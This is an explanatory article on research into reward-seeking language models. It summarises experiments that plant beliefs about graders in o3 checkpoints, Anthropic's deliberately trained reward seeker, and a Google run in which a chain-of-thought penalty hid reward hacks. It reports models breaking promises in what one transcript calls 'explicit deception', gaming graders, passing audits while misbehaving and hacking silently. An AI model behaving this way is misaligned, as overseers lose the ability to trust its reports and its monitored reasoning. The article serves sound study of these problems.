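Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%. The gap is +30 points, so the model leans toward the grader. If it followed users, the gap would be negative. If reading about comprehensions only made them more likely in general, both copies would write more of them and the gap would stay at zero.

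The other party was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, included as a control because it should matter little in coding. The researchers also paired these three with one another, for six pairings in all. They retrained 36 copies of every checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairings, three features and two directions.

### What changed during o3's training

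Højmark and colleagues studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The late model had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically rather than to authorities in general.

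The increase was clearest on short Python problems and on a test about keeping a promise. It was smaller and sometimes uncertain on a set of ordinary programming exercises and on a test that mixes coding with moral dilemmas.

The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 trials:

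| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Percentages near 0 or 100 can't get much closer to those limits, so Højmark and colleagues compare most results in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.75 to 4.2.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before training on any documents. The documents about completion changed that rate little, while those in which the grader rewards honesty nearly ended the behavior. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all discuss honesty and promises. The same contrast between checkpoints appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

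In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that its responses usually pass if the tests pass, makes the commitment and breaks it, calling this "explicit deception". The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity. In separate tests for this behavior, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, even though changing their beliefs about the grader affected them very differently.

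### How far to trust the measurement

Both copies of a checkpoint faced the same tasks, so neither a fixed habit nor a rule tied to cues in the prompt can explain why they behaved differently. The difference must come from the documents. Højmark and colleagues matched the amount of text about each party and kept the tone and structure similar. Every checkpoint read the same documents, so any remaining difference in how convincing the two sets were can't easily explain why the gap grew. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or reasoned longer and so had more chances to recall them, and found that neither accounted for the increase.

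The researchers checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For instance, the copy trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap between grader and users on comprehensions. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, partly because the original model already favored the grader. So a single gap is harder to interpret than a change in the gap between checkpoints.

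Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood's staff had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more readily than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' cheating methods, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

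The finding may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat it with Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have encouraged it, or the documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause.

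Their evidence of an increase comes from one training run, and their tests involve code and short tasks. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, because a model might reason about graders when it sees unit tests but not when it answers a patient. Their results can't be applied to rubric-trained prose without a new test.

The method doesn't reveal a motive either. The gap would look the same whether a model valued approval for its own sake or pursued it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that current models are probably trying to please the grader without ulterior motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training might favor, and doesn't single it out as the one that will emerge.

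### Anthropic's deliberately trained reward seeker

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately tried to produce a model that aims at its grader. They ran reinforcement learning on 80 environments (tasks paired with the program or judge that scores them) that they had identified as open to reward hacking. The trained model behaved badly in situations far removed from those tasks. Naboulsi draws no conclusion about deception from invented citations and describes this experiment as a useful contrast.

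Qi and colleagues looked for patterns in which the model reasoned about how it was being graded and how to maximize its score. They found one such pattern, which they call grader sycophancy, in 27% of episodes (individual attempts at a task). But in Anthropic's automated behavioral audit and many of its standard alignment tests, the model seemed overall "as aligned as the initial checkpoint".

One possible explanation is that a model that serves graders behaves well in audits because they resemble grading. The audits may also have missed the situations in which the model misbehaved. Either way, a good result on such tests is weak evidence that a model isn't serving its grader. Qi and colleagues chose the environments for their flaws, so the 27% doesn't indicate how common the pattern is in ordinary training. Their experiment also didn't concern writing style.

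Højmark and colleagues summarize Anthropic's reports of milder signs in its ordinary models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads internal activations found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 during training tasks, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. The representation was therefore helping it earn reward, which nobody could have found by reading its answers.

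### Why varied training may favor it

If a model rarely reasons about its grader at first, something in training has to make that reasoning more common than simpler habits that also raise the score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for studying this, Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is anything a model's output can have more or less often, from a phrase to a way of reasoning. The framework breaks down the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure them. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

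A simple calculation, separate from the framework's own mathematics, shows why this is plausible. As in the goblin calculation, suppose that each update in which a trait helps raises its log-odds by a fixed amount, here 0.01. Over 600 updates, the odds of a trait that always helps grow by a factor of $e^{6}$, or about 400. Suppose also that the model starts out adding a medical disclaimer in 1% of answers, which helps only on medical prompts, and working out what the grader rewards in 0.01% of answers, which helps on every prompt.

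| Training prompts | Disclaimer habit at the end | Reasoning about the grader at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All medical | 80% | 4% |
| One-tenth medical, nine other fields | 2% | 4% |

With only medical prompts, the disclaimer easily outcompetes reasoning about the grader. With ten fields, the disclaimer gets 60 useful updates instead of 600 and hardly spreads, while reasoning about the grader grows as much as before. The example assumes that such reasoning always helps and that the traits don't interfere with each other. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model, in which enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it starts out very rare.

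This argument applies to any trait that earns reward across many subjects, and some stylistic habits do. A sentence of self-praise, for example, can fit an answer in medicine, physics or law. If every judge gives credit for it, training on varied prompts will spread self-praise just as well as it spreads reasoning about graders.

If half the graders reward self-praise and the other half penalize it equally, a policy that always writes it has no advantage on average. A policy that praises itself only when the prompt indicates a grader that rewards it would still score higher. Training with conflicting graders could therefore remove a visible habit while rewarding attention to the grader. If nothing in the prompt indicates which grader will score the response, the policy can't adapt to it, and training should no longer reward that attention.

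### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers can also penalize signs of a behavior in a model's text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described what happened when a Google training run accidentally penalized shortcut-taking in a model's written reasoning.

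Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model's reasoning gave no sign of the hack rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

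If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459, while hacks the model mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted only words would have seen a large improvement even though the hacking had got worse.

In a comparable run whose grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the silence. However, when OpenAI found that some of its graders had been able to read the reasoning of models in training, it presented evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

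Google's run doesn't show that the model understood the penalty, because GRPO could have made incriminating sentences rarer in the same way it makes rewarded sentences more common. For stylistic habits, this means that penalizing a phrase directly changes only how often the phrase appears. A criterion against self-praise may remove the sentence "all instructions are followed" without making the model follow the instructions. Readers still benefit from not having to read the sentence, but its absence isn't evidence that the model now follows instructions.

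### Inferring a grader from self-praise

Of the habits researchers have linked to grading, self-certification looks most like an attempt to influence a grader, because it doesn't help the reader. A phrase search flagged self-certifying claims in three-quarters of one rubric-trained policy's answers.

Ordinary reinforcement can still produce these habits. In CHERRL, a fixed bonus was enough, even though the policy never saw a description of it. The policy that made false compliance claims may have picked them up from its example answers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticizes how models exaggerate their success, but acknowledges that the exaggeration may come from training environments that structurally reward it, and then carry over to real use.

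In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a two-billion-parameter model on rewards it gave itself. After each answer, a follow-up message asked the model for a number from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and that number was the reward. One run ended with the model writing "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". Others ended with claims of having feelings, expressions of love for the universe, or strings of hyphenated words. All 60 runs began from the same model. If the policies had learned what their common grader rewarded, the results would probably have been more similar. The variety looks more like reinforcement of whatever happened to score well early on, although Zhong calls the work a toy project and didn't test this explanation.

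Self-praise is evidence that a policy serves its grader only to the extent that it is more common in policies that do than in those that don't. Suppose 10% of rubric-trained policies serve their graders, and that 60% of these praise their own answers, compared with 40% of the rest. Seeing self-praise then raises the probability that a policy serves its grader from 10% to only 14%, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 7%. Nobody has measured the real numbers, but self-praise is unlikely to separate the two groups much better than this, because a fixed bonus can create it.

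### Clean prose from a model that serves its grader

The absence of bad habits is no better as evidence, because a model that aims at its grader will write whatever the grader rewards. In another of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, the late o3 checkpoint writes that graders reward single quotes and produces a correct program that uses them throughout. A reader would see nothing wrong with the program. If the grader rewarded brevity, accurate sources and plain sentences, a model with the same disposition would write answers with all three.

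A model that aims at its grader might lose its bad habits sooner than other models. Once it had learned that a new judge penalizes self-praise, it could stop at once, while a policy with a fixed habit would need many updates. A developer who tracked only the frequency of self-praise might mistake this quick improvement for better alignment. But the model could still give wrong answers when the grader was absent or could not detect the error, if it had no other reason to get them right.

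A test for rubric-trained writing could follow the same design as the test on o3. Researchers would take checkpoints from before and after rubric training and make two copies of each. They would train one copy on documents describing a grader that rewards closing statements about an answer's quality and users who dislike them, and the other on documents describing the reverse. If the habit is fixed, both copies of the later checkpoint should keep it about equally often. If rubric training taught the policy to aim for what its grader rewards, those copies should differ in how often they use such statements, and by more than the copies of the earlier checkpoint. Researchers could also include a preference that no rubric had rewarded, such as opening with a date, to check that the policy was using the new information and not just returning to a practiced habit.

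The policies in most published rubric experiments have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and it isn't clear that models this small would learn enough from the documents to act on them. A researcher would first have to ask each copy what its grader prefers, and then check that it recalls the answer while writing about medicine or science. Højmark and colleagues found that even their larger models sometimes could state the planted facts when asked directly but failed to use them in a task.
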